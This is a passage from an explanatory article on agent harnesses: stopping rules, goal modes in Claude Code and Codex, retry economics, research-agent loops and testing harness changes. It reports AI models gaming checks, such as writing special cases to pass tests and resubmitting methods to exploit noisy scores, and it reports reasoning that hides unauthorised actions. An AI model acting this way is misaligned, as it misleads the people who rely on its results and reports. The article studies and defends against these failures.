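| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Don't write special cases to pass tests | 1 |

Honest passes stayed at 28 or 29 out of 30 in every condition. Ghosh tested these sentences mainly on one model, and other models may respond differently. In Phan and colleagues' tests, reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when given one of the reminders.

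Asking the worker what it did can also help. When Ghosh asked for a final report on the changes and anything the user should know, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. The model's visible reasoning is a less reliable source. The technology news site The Decoder reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cheating cases.

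A worker facing an impossible task also needs a way to stop without cheating. Zhong and colleagues let workers end the run by flagging the task for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A worker with this option can also give up on a task it could have solved, and scores on the original tasks fell slightly. Claude Code's `/goal` command also has a verdict for impossible tasks.

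The option to stop helps only if the worker recognises when it can't succeed. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) made tasks impossible by removing tools they required. Even the best of nine models wrongly continued on 23.5% of them, and continuing often used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early.

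## Deciding when to stop

A worker that can't recognise an impossible task will keep trying as long as the harness restarts it. The harness therefore needs stopping conditions other than success. It also has to record which one ended the run, because each calls for a different response. More money might help a run that spent its budget, but it won't help one whose goal is impossible.

### Six ways for a run to end

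The table applies six endings to the earlier goal of getting search latency at the 95th percentile below 120 ms.

| Ending | In the search example | What the run should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | Three benchmark runs come in below 120 ms and the tests pass | The outputs, and the commit they apply to |
| Impossible | Every search must call an outside service that takes 150 ms | The measurement that rules out success, and what would have to change |
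| Budget spent | The fifth and last attempt reaches 131 ms | The best version so far, its result and the next idea to try |
| No progress | Three attempts in a row stay at about 135 ms | What each attempt changed and what it measured |
| Unrecoverable error | The account runs out of credit | The error, the last completed step and any half-finished edits |
| A person needed | Leaving archived documents out of the search would meet the target | The decision to make, and the evidence for each option |

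Impossibility is the hardest of these to establish. Three failed attempts show only that those three approaches failed, while the 150 ms measurement rules out every approach that keeps the outside service. Without evidence that rules out a whole class of approaches like this, it is accurate to record only "no progress".

Running out of budget is easy to mistake for success, because the last report usually describes real improvements. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)* gives the example of a checkout service that has improved from 180 ms to 130 ms against a target of 120 ms when the budget runs out. The goal is then budget-limited, not complete. OpenAI asks for progress reports that name the current checkpoint, what Codex has verified, what remains and whether it is blocked. Those four items would also make a good final record for most of the endings above.

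### Stopping early and running on

Stopping a run too early leaves unfinished work for someone else to discover, and letting it go on too long wastes money and can break something that already worked. Mesh Intelligence's *The Loop Is the Easy Part* describes a planning agent that kept proposing work after every requirement had a passing test. It suggested better error handling, more edge cases and clearer code, and each suggestion was reasonable by itself. The developer fixed this by ending the cycle once every requirement has a passing test and no proposed task traces to an unmet requirement.

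That rule works only if someone wrote the requirements down first, and even then a test may not check everything its requirement covers. Mesh Intelligence concludes that no automatic stopping rule can fully replace a person, citing Rice's theorem. By this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. That rules out a universal checker, but not a proof or a thorough test for one particular program. The stronger, practical argument for keeping a person involved is that tests and requirements have gaps.

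*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) includes both stopping errors in its categories of failure. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the study's dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven multi-agent frameworks, with 14 kinds of failure. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives smaller figures for the study, five frameworks and 150 tasks, and reports that clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to fix the failures.

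*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own investigation agents. Repeated steps were the most common failure, at 15.7%. Failing to recognise that the task was complete accounted for 12.4%, and stopping before it was complete for 6.2%.

Which stopping problem is more likely depends on the task. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) found that single agents stopped early more often on benchmarks whose steps depend little on each other, such as Deep Research Bench II. It attributes this partly to long contexts, in which the agent loses track of the remaining steps. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where later steps depend heavily on earlier ones, groups of agents were more likely to deadlock, with each agent waiting for something another had to provide.

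A cap on the length of a run prevents endless loops but can also stop a run too early. Mesh Intelligence cites a study of SWE-bench in which the median task took 41 to 58 passes of the inner loop and hard tasks took 175 or more. A cap of 60 would cut off the hard tasks, while a cap of 200 would let a hopeless attempt at an ordinary task run for more than three times the usual length. A time limit adapts better to slow tasks, but it can stop the agent mid-edit and leave a function half-written. The harness can reduce that damage by committing whenever the checks pass and returning to the last commit after a cut-off.

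Dart's *Harness Flow*, the documentation for an agent that builds apps, describes two caps enforced by ordinary code, one on the model calls in a run and one on repair attempts. Errors from the code analyser, the compiler and the running app all count against the same repair limit, so a worker that keeps replacing one kind of error with another still runs out of attempts, and the run fails.

### Claude Code's goal command

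With Claude Code's `/goal` command, a second model decides whether to continue. After each turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason:

- Not yet met: Claude starts another turn and takes the reason as guidance.
- Met: Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved.
- Impossible: Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason.

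The small model runs no commands, so an error in Claude's report can lead to a wrong verdict. That verdict can end a run that could have succeeded (a mistaken "impossible") or cause an unnecessary turn (a mistaken "not yet met").

Claude Code has a separate rule for lack of progress. If Claude answers the evaluator for several turns in a row without using a tool, the harness stops the loop, prints a warning and returns control to the user. The goal stays set, and evaluation resumes after the user's next prompt.

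A turn limit written into the goal is less strict than a cap in code, because Claude reports its progress against the limit and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the run has reached it. If someone resumes a closed session, Claude Code restores the goal but resets its turn count, timer and token count, so the status display understates the totals.

A turn can also fail because of an error outside the task. According to Anthropic, recent versions handle these in three ways in an interactive session:

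| Error | Response |
|---|---|
| Failed login, exhausted credit, an unavailable model, or a context that is too long even after compaction | Clear the goal, so the person must fix the cause and set it again |
| Overloaded server or dropped connection | Retry up to three times, then pause |
| Rate limit, usage limit, or a hook that ended the turn | Pause with the goal still set |

The distinction saves money and time, because retrying often fixes a dropped connection but never fixes a lack of credit. An exception is when another program, such as the desktop app, manages the login. Claude Code then leaves the goal active because that program can restore access without the person's help.

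The evaluator doesn't judge a turn that ends while a background command is still running, because the result that matters may not exist yet. The first check-in is due after 30 minutes of waiting. Claude reads the output of the running tasks and stops or repairs any that are stuck. The next check-in comes an hour later, and later ones follow every two hours. An idle session gets at most three check-ins between the person's prompts, so the last comes about three and a half hours into the wait. A command that hangs after that may stay stuck until the person returns.

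Setting a goal doesn't change what Claude may do without permission. In manual mode, an overnight run can stop at its first unapproved command and wait until morning.

### A script in a stop hook

The `/goal` command is built on a stop hook, a check that Claude Code runs whenever Claude finishes a turn. Users can also write a stop hook in the settings file, where it applies to every session in that file's scope. A stop hook can send a prompt to a model, as `/goal` does, or run a script.

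Vaughan's *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* suggests several goals for this kind of loop, including converting all 47 components of a web interface to a newer style. Suppose the worker converts 30, runs the tests, which pass, and reports that the migration is complete. The `/goal` evaluator sees the passing tests and a confident summary, and might miss that only 30 files appear in the conversation. A script can search the folder for components in the old style, find the remaining 17 and prevent the run from ending.

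The script's result doesn't depend on Claude's account, and running it takes almost no compute. But if it searches for `extends React.Component`, it misses a file that uses the equally valid `extends Component`. It also can't report that a task is impossible unless someone adds that result. For example, a component that relies on an abandoned library might have no equivalent in the new style, and the script would send Claude back to it after every turn. A script that can block a run from ending therefore needs to count how often it does so, let the run end after a set number of blocks, and report which check was still failing.

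The two kinds of hook work well together. A script can check the parts of the condition that a command can test, and a model can judge whether the rest has been met or has become impossible to meet.

### Codex's goal mode

OpenAI lets Codex, the agent doing the work, decide when its task is complete. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the text of a goal serves as both the starting prompt and the criteria for this decision. The guide to goals adds that Codex must base the decision on evidence such as files, test results and logs.

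When a turn ends, the harness starts another only if the goal is active and within budget, nothing else is running and the person has no message waiting. It then adds a hidden prompt to the conversation. CSDN, a Chinese site for developers, and 60ke, in *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, both reproduce this prompt from the Codex source code, and their copies agree closely. Under it, Codex must:

- keep the whole objective and not redefine success as a smaller or easier task
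- derive the separate requirements from the goal and any files it refers to
- find current evidence for each requirement without relying on its memory of earlier work
- count a passing test only after confirming that it covers the requirement
- keep working wherever the evidence is missing, weak or indirect.

The prompt requires the audit to "prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work". In the migration example, this should lead Codex to list all 47 components and inspect each one. The audit is better than a request to look for mistakes because it directs Codex to new evidence. But Codex is still reviewing its own work, so its list can omit a requirement it misread at the start.

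Codex sets a goal's status by calling a tool that accepts only "complete" or "blocked". The person or the harness controls pausing, resuming and budget limits. According to *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026), the version that OpenAI built in April 2026 had no "blocked" value, so a worker had no status for reporting that its task was impossible.

Codex may use the "blocked" status only after the same obstacle has persisted for three consecutive turns and it can't make meaningful progress without the user's help or some outside change. This rule keeps it from giving up at the first difficulty, but adds at least two turns when the obstacle is plainly permanent, such as a missing password. The instructions also forbid the status when the work would merely "benefit from clarification". Wojcik, by contrast, advises marking an ambiguous task as blocked instead of guessing. Guessing is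 reasonable when tests will expose a bad guess, but it's better to ask when several later steps would build on the answer.

When the token budget runs out, the harness marks the goal as budget-limited and tells Codex not to start new substantive work. Codex summarises its progress, lists what remains and suggests a next step. It must not mark the goal complete just because the budget has run out. This soft stop avoids the half-written function that a time limit can leave, but it depends on the model following the instruction. It can also overshoot the budget, because the harness updates the count only after tool calls and at the end of turns. A team with a strict limit also needs a second cap, set above the token budget, that ends the process.

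According to CSDN, the budget counts output and new input but not input that the server reuses from its cache. In a long session, such as the earlier example of a hundred passes, only a small fraction of the five million tokens sent would count toward it if the cache worked throughout.

Early versions had faults that affected stopping. Vaughan reports that compaction in the middle of a turn could remove the audit instructions. The agent might then treat passing tests as proof that it had finished and close the goal too soon. The goal remained in a database, but the harness supplied the full prompt only at the start of a continuation. Codex also does not continue a goal in plan mode, where it proposes work without carrying it out. The screen still showed the goal as active, so a user could wait for work that would not start. Codex had reached version 0.170.0 by 18 November 2026, according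 to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so its prompts and behaviour may have changed since these accounts.

Hermes, Nous Research's agent, uses a third design. *Persistent Goals (/goal)* credits Codex with the idea, but in Hermes a separate judge decides when to stop, as in Claude Code.

| Design | Who decides that the work is finished | What the decision rests on | Limit on spending |
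|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's `/goal` | A small separate model | The conversation | A clause that the same model judges |
| Stop hook with a script | The script | Whatever the script runs | A counter, if the author adds one |
| Codex's goal mode | The worker | Its own audit of files and results | A token budget that the harness counts |
| Hermes's `/goal` | A small separate model | The worker's last response | A turn budget |

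### Detecting a stuck agent

Codex, like Claude Code, treats a turn without tool calls as a warning sign. If a continuation makes no tool calls, Codex doesn't automatically start another. This catches a worker that only talks about what it will do, but not one that is stuck and keeps calling tools. One user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, describes Codex adding tests and reviewers while the task grew more complex and got no closer to the result the user wanted.

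A repeated step alone is a poor reason to stop a run, because agents often need to repeat a command, such as rerunning a test after an edit. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repeated steps in 71% of the successful runs by Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of the failed ones. A rule that stopped runs at the first repeated step would have ended most of the successful ones.

A harness can avoid many of these false alarms by looking at what changed between the repeats:

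- The worker runs the same command and gets the same result, with no file changed in between.
- The project's files return to an earlier state, which happens when a worker alternates between two fixes.
- The same check fails for the same reason after an attempted repair.
- The measure named in the goal, such as latency, has not improved for a set number of attempts.

The harness can detect a return to an earlier state by computing a fingerprint of the files after each turn and comparing it with earlier fingerprints. Each sign that a worker is stuck can also have a harmless cause. A worker waiting for a slow build may run the same status command twenty times, so that command needs a time limit instead of a repeat limit. A large migration can break many tests before it repairs any, so a rule based on the number of failing tests has to allow a temporary rise.

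An agent may be stuck because of a bad assumption in its current context, in which case a fresh session with a short note of what failed could succeed. A harness might therefore start a new session at the first alarm and stop with a "no progress" record at the second. The harness itself has to count the alarms, as it does with capped attempts.

### When another attempt is worth paying for

Another attempt may not be worthwhile even if the agent isn't visibly stuck, because each failure makes it more likely that it can't do the task. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the agent can do a task, and that if it can, each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success. Each attempt costs $1, success is worth $20, and the checker never makes a mistake.

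Imagine 1,000 such tasks. The agent can do 700 of them, and its first attempt solves 40% of those, or 280. That leaves 420 tasks that it can do and 300 that it can't. The second attempt solves 40% of the 420, which is 168 of the 720 remaining tasks, or 23.3%. Continuing in this way gives the following figures:

| Failures so far | Unsolved tasks it can do | Tasks it can't do | Chance the next attempt succeeds | Expected value of that attempt |
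|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 300 | 28.0% | $5.60 |
| 1 | 420 | 300 | 23.3% | $4.67 |
| 2 | 252 | 300 | 18.3% | $3.65 |
| 3 | 151 | 300 | 13.4% | $2.68 |
| 4 | 91 | 300 | 9.3% | $1.86 |
| 5 | 54 | 300 | 6.1% | $1.23 |
| 6 | 33 | 300 | 3.9% | $0.79 |

After five failures, another attempt costs $1 and is worth $1.23 on average. After six, it is worth only $0.79, so the loop should stop. Later attempts are no more likely to succeed, so none of them would be worth $1 either.

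Bayes' rule gives the same result for any starting figures. Let *d* be the chance that the agent can do the task, *r* its success rate per attempt if it can, *c* the cost of an attempt and *V* the value of success. An agent that can do the task fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *r*)*ⁿ*, and one that can't do it always fails. Therefore:

```
chance it can do the task after n failures = d(1 − r)ⁿ / (d(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − d)
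chance the next attempt succeeds           = r × the chance above
try again while                              V × the chance of success > c
```

With a cap of six attempts, the loop solves 66.7% of tasks and makes 3.5 attempts on average, for a net gain of $9.88 per task. A cap of five or seven lowers the gain by less than ten cents. With a cap of 20, the loop solves 70.0% of tasks but spends so much on impossible ones that the gain drops to $6.25. If success is worth $100 instead of $20, the best cap rises only from six to nine, because each failure cuts the odds that the agent can do the task by 40%.

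Feedback makes a feasible task more likely to succeed on the next attempt, which also makes another failure much stronger evidence that the task is impossible. Suppose the error messages from each failure raise the success rate on feasible tasks from 40% to 50% on the second attempt, then to 60%, 70% and 80%. The second attempt now has a 29.2% chance of success, slightly higher than the first. After five failures, the next attempt has only a 1.3% chance, so the loop should stop one attempt sooner than it would without feedback. It still solves more tasks, 69.5% of the total.

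Partial progress is also evidence of whether the agent can do the task. Suppose the measure of progress improves in 60% of failed attempts at feasible tasks, but in only 20% of attempts at impossible ones. An attempt then has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 probability of failing without improvement if the task is feasible, and 0.8 if it is impossible. Each such failure multiplies the odds that the task is feasible by 0.3, compared with 0.6 for a failure when progress is ignored. After three failures without improvement, the next attempt has a 2.4% chance of success, and the loop should stop. A failure with improvement multiplies the odds by 1.8, so one such failure raises the next attempt's chance of success from 28% to 32%. This supports using a "no progress" rule that is stricter than the overall cap.

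An imperfect checker is a reason to stop earlier. If it accepts all right work but also 10% of wrong work, each rejection lowers the chance that the task is feasible by as much as it would with a perfect checker. After five rejections, the sixth attempt has a 6.1% chance of being right and a 9.4% chance of being wrong but accepted, so a result accepted on that attempt is more likely to be wrong than right.

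A team can estimate *d* and *r* from its own logs by comparing the success rates of first and second attempts. If *x* is the share of tasks solved on the first attempt and *y* is the share of the remaining tasks solved on the second, then *r* = 1 − *y*(1 − *x*)/*x* and *d* = *x*/*r*. With *x* = 0.28 and *y* = 0.233, this gives the original values of *r* = 40% and *d* = 70%. The estimate assumes that the second attempt doesn't benefit from the first, and that tasks divide cleanly into feasible and impossible.

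The estimate is also imprecise. With 1,000 tasks, the sampling error in *y* alone means the best cap could be anywhere from four to ten attempts. The exact cap matters little here, since a cap of six would lose $0.27 per task if the best cap were at one end of that range and $0.63 if it were at the other.

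## Loops for research agents

Software can check more of the result in some research tasks than in others. A proof checker can verify every step of a formal proof. A script can compare an experiment's score with earlier ones, but scores vary by chance. Only experts can judge whether a paper answers its question.

### Proofs that a machine can check

In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) describe Aria, a harness that has Claude Code write proofs for the proof checker Coq. Their main target was Iris, a library for proving that programs behave correctly when parallel tasks share memory. They removed the proof of each lemma (a small theorem that larger proofs build on), left its statement in place and had Claude Opus 4.7 write a new proof. The agent had no access to the internet or version history, so it couldn't look up the original proof.

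Before each edit, the harness's scripts reject any change that adds an import, assumes the goal as an axiom or uses `Admitted`, a Coq command that accepts a lemma without a proof. Before each shell command, another script blocks deletions and builds, because a faulty build can leave files that derail later attempts. At the end of the turn, Coq checks the file, a script confirms that the lemma is still there and unaltered, and a linter checks the style.

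If Coq rejects the proof, the harness returns the line that failed, the error message and the goal still open at that line. Suppose the agent is proving that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", and its last step supplies P where the goal is Q. The harness returns that step, the error and the open goal, Q. Some proof steps run forever without an error, so the harness stops any step that runs longer than 300 seconds and reports a timeout.

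The next attempt starts with this message and continues the same session, so the agent can see what it has already tried. A session can cover up to six neighbouring lemmas, which often share ideas, before the harness opens a new session. After 30 failed attempts, the harness records the lemma as failed and moves on.

No lemma reached that limit in any of the four collections. The last one used Lean, another proof checker:

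| Collection | Lemmas proved | Proved on the first attempt | Most retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris core | 4,257 of 4,257 | 79.2% | 28 |
| Safety proofs for Rust's standard libraries | 217 of 217 | 73% | 13 |
| reglang, on regular languages | 318 of 318 | 75.5% | 6 |
| Parts of Iris not yet ported to Lean | 72 of 72 | 90.3% | 1 |

The Iris core took about 380 hours of model time, or 321 seconds per lemma on average. The hardest lemma took 4.7 hours. A proof checker never accepts an incorrect proof of the theorem as written, so extra attempts only take more time, and a generous cap on retries is reasonable. A cap of ten would have left unproved the lemma that needed 28 retries.

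Earlier systems, which followed proof strategies designed by people, proved about 12% to 48% of their benchmarks. Kan and colleagues conclude that such strategies are unnecessary. But the earlier systems also used other models, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loop from that of Opus 4.7. The model clearly matters, since the open-weight Kimi K2.6 took about seven times as long as Opus 4.7 to prove all 40 short lemmas in a set, using the same harness. On proofs longer than roughly fifty lines, Kimi often used up all its attempts.

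Opus 4.7 may also have seen the published Iris proofs in training, though Kan and colleagues found that the model's proofs differed from the originals except in trivial cases. The 72 Lean lemmas are a better test because nobody had proved them in Lean, although Coq proofs of the same mathematics existed.

Even a perfect proof checker is not enough if the agent can edit the file. The agent can delete the lemma or weaken its statement, and Coq will still accept the file. The script that looks for the original lemma catches both changes.

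### A release that was only partly checked

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, but only some of the results had been formally checked. An unreleased model wrote the manuscripts during an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. They form 372 families of related results. OpenAI published Lean versions of many proofs and warned that some of the others could contain errors. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

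Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which relays a report by Retraction Watch. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the error, but Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

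When a loop attempts thousands of problems, even a review that rarely passes wrong work can let many errors through. A formal check would catch them, but it takes extra work. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The model took about 88 hours to find the claimed solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A loop that can't formalise everything could start with the results that others depend on, since errors in those results spread.

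A Lean proof also establishes only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Aria largely avoided this problem because experts had already written the statements in Iris, and the harness checked that the agent did not change them.

### Keeping whatever scores better

Most experiments have no proof to check, but many produce a number. Autoresearch, a small project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has an agent improve the training of a small language model. The score is the number of bits the model needs per byte to encode text held back from training, so lower is better. *Karpathy's Autoresearch*, a lesson on the project, gives the loop:

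1. The agent edits the training program to try an idea, and commits the change.
2. The program trains a model for five minutes.
3. The agent reads the score from the log and records it. If the run crashed, it tries a fix or moves on.
4. If the score improved, the change stays. Otherwise, the agent restores the last version it kept.

The loop has no stop condition. It runs about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight, according to Karpathy in *AutoResearch Explorer*. The agent may edit only the training program, not the data preparation or the evaluation (techntrek, 2026).

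The fixed five-minute limit makes runs comparable but favours changes that improve results quickly. In one series, the agent kept a change that halved the amount of text in each training step, which let the model take more steps in five minutes. The same change might not help in a week-long run.

The keep-or-discard rule also rejects any change that helps only in combination with another. Suppose one change worsens the score from 1.00 to 1.01, but adding a second improves it to 0.98. Autoresearch would undo the first change before trying the second, unless the agent happened to make both at once.

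Evolutionary search can avoid this by keeping many versions of a program. A model proposes changes to some of them, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better ones become starting points for further changes. A version that scores 1.01 can be kept long enough to lead to one that scores 0.98. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, searches for algorithms in this way. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list it among systems that rely on automatic scoring and note its reported improvements on mathematical and computing tasks.

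### How chance selects a winner

Both kinds of search pick the best of many scores, and the best score is usually a lucky one. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, and random error shifts each score by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Any one change has only a 0.7% chance of appearing at least 1.23 points better than it is. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰, or about 50%. On average, the best of them appears about 1.25 points better. This apparent gain grows with the number of attempts:

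| Useless changes tried | Average apparent gain of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 points |
| 100 | 1.25 points |
| 1,000 | 1.62 points |

Scoring the winner again on fresh data exposes the error, because the luck in the first score doesn't affect the second. On the second test, a useless change averages zero and has only a 0.6% chance of reaching 1.25 points again, while a change that really adds 1.25 points would average 1.25.

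The rerun has to vary whatever may have made the first result lucky. If it was the random numbers used in training, a second run with different ones is enough. If the test questions happened to suit the change, the rerun needs new questions, because the same ones would repeat the error.

Rerunning only the winner can still miss a good change. If one of the 100 changes really adds a point and the other 99 do nothing, the good one ranks first only about 32% of the time, but it is in the top ten about 76% of the time. It is better to rerun each of the top ten several times and choose the one with the best new average. This second choice brings back a smaller version of the same bias, so the reported figure should come from a third set of data that was not used for either choice.

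A loop like autoresearch has a version of this problem at every step. If it compares each new score with the best so far, it will keep about four of 100 useless changes, because the *n*th change sets a record by luck with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The Garry's List article *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* describes 83 experiments, of which the agent kept 15, and claims that all 15 helped. Luck alone would produce only about four, so some of the gains were probably real, but a single score for each change can't show which ones.

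### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a similar loop with several defences against false gains. Its agents looked for ways to train a language model out of unwanted behaviour such as deception or sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. The work came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents worked in parallel on each of ten kinds of failure, starting from a shared survey of earlier research.

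In each round, an agent begins a fresh session, reads its notes and the shared leaderboard, and chooses a training method. It writes a short paper describing the method, which the harness freezes before any result exists so that the agent can't change its explanation to fit the outcome. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The agent then trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate evaluator scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents to see. The loop stops after 48 hours or when scores level off.

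The score combines results from three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluator calculates the fraction of the gap that the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Going from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The evaluator then takes the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if the result on any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 0% of three gaps therefore scores zero, although the ordinary average is 40%.

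Chen and colleagues tested the methods on another benchmark that the agents never saw, drawn from a different domain or a new set of scenarios. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. They then used the same benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. In a separate audit of the chosen methods, another model invented new situations to provoke the failure. The audit wasn't used in the selection, so it avoids the bias described above. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case, and also on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to new tests.

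The check on general ability was weaker. It rejected a method only if its score on an ability test dropped by clearly more than chance would explain. Scores on following instructions fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet all ten passed. Any one drop could be noise, but drops for all ten suggest a real decline. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that ability is unchanged.

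Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety also proposed ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues caution against treating this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents could keep trying for two days. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If the noise is 0.5 points, as assumed earlier, choosing the best of 150 equally good methods would add about 1.3 points by luck.

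Some agents exploited this luck deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same method hoping for a better score. One agent reasoned that it was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A harness can remove the incentive to resubmit by detecting a repeated method and averaging its scores instead of keeping the highest.

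In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising for the audit itself, so this experiment had no independent test, unlike the main one.

### Two papers that experts rejected

All of those agents had a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues instead tested agents on open-ended research. They gave the agents the main questions of two papers that weren't yet public and had each paper's authors grade the results. Both papers had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character.

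Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for logistics, a bug in the harness, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. The authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own.

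Both authors nevertheless rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their best ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the results were weak. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out its initial ideas within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that the kind of detector it wanted could not exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the paper's authors, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

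AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside review tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The rejections don't show that the agents' own reviewer can recognise good research, since it saw only bad papers and might reject everything.

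The sample is very small, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the study's organisers were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The organisers have released the reviews so that others can check them.

A harness could have caught some of these failures, but mostly the simpler ones:

| Failure | What a harness could do | What it couldn't fix |
|---|---|---|
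| Both papers went over the nine-page limit | Count the pages before accepting the paper | Nothing, for this failure |
| One agent never used a review tool it was told to use | Refuse to finish until the review exists | Whether the agent acts on the review |
| Exploration ended early | Block the writing stage until a set time | Whether the agent explores good ideas |
| Over half the model budget was left unused | Start another round | Whether the extra work helps |
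| Experiments were too small | Require a minimum sample and some real data | Whether the data suit the question |
| The agents never started over after repeated rejections | Open a fresh session without the old approach | Whether the next approach is better |

The study's harness tried to enforce exploration by making the agent wait 48 hours before writing, but another agent could waive the delay if it judged the exploration sufficient. A fixed rule would have been harder to get around.

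The researchers also tried restarting an agent that stopped early. They repeated the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and an outer loop that sent the agent back to work with a new review until its $3,000 budget ran out. This took just over two days. The agent spent most of the money on trying hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. Its experiments were again too small, and the paper again made no new contribution. A separate budget for each stage would have reserved some money for larger experiments, but the agent would still have had to choose ones worth running.

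The experts could see what was wrong with both papers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a worse case, in which AI safety research looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor agents notice.

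## Testing whether a harness change helps

An agent often gets different results when it repeats the same task, so a few good runs can't show whether a new critic, gate or stopping rule has helped. A useful test compares runs with and without the change, keeps everything else the same, and covers enough tasks to separate the change's effect from chance.

### A paired comparison

The basic test is to run the same model on the same tasks with and without the change, keeping the model version, effort setting, time limit and network access the same. The underlying harness version must also stay the same, because popular coding harnesses ship more than two releases a day, according to a study cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). The grader must be separate from the change. If a new check both decides when the loop stops and grades the result, every result it accepts will look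 right.

Testing every version of a harness on the same tasks prevents an easier batch of tasks from outweighing the effect of the change. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired version of the benchmark that OpenAI audited, ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

The old version should also run twice to show how much results vary when nothing changes. Liu and Han did this with seven models and three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent). On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the median rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching to another harness also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

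A single run can mislead even on a large set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 other tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

The comparison should count all the costs, including review, repairs and failed runs. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks at $1 per task, and adding a critic raises this to 66 at $1.20 per task. The cost per solved task rises from $1.67 to $1.82, and each of the six extra solutions costs $3.33. But if a person paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes on each wrong result, the critic lowers the total cost from $700 to $630. When Zhang and colleagues compared 17 checking designs, they counted the cost of the worker, the critic and the repairs,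 but not of people's time.

### How many tasks the test needs

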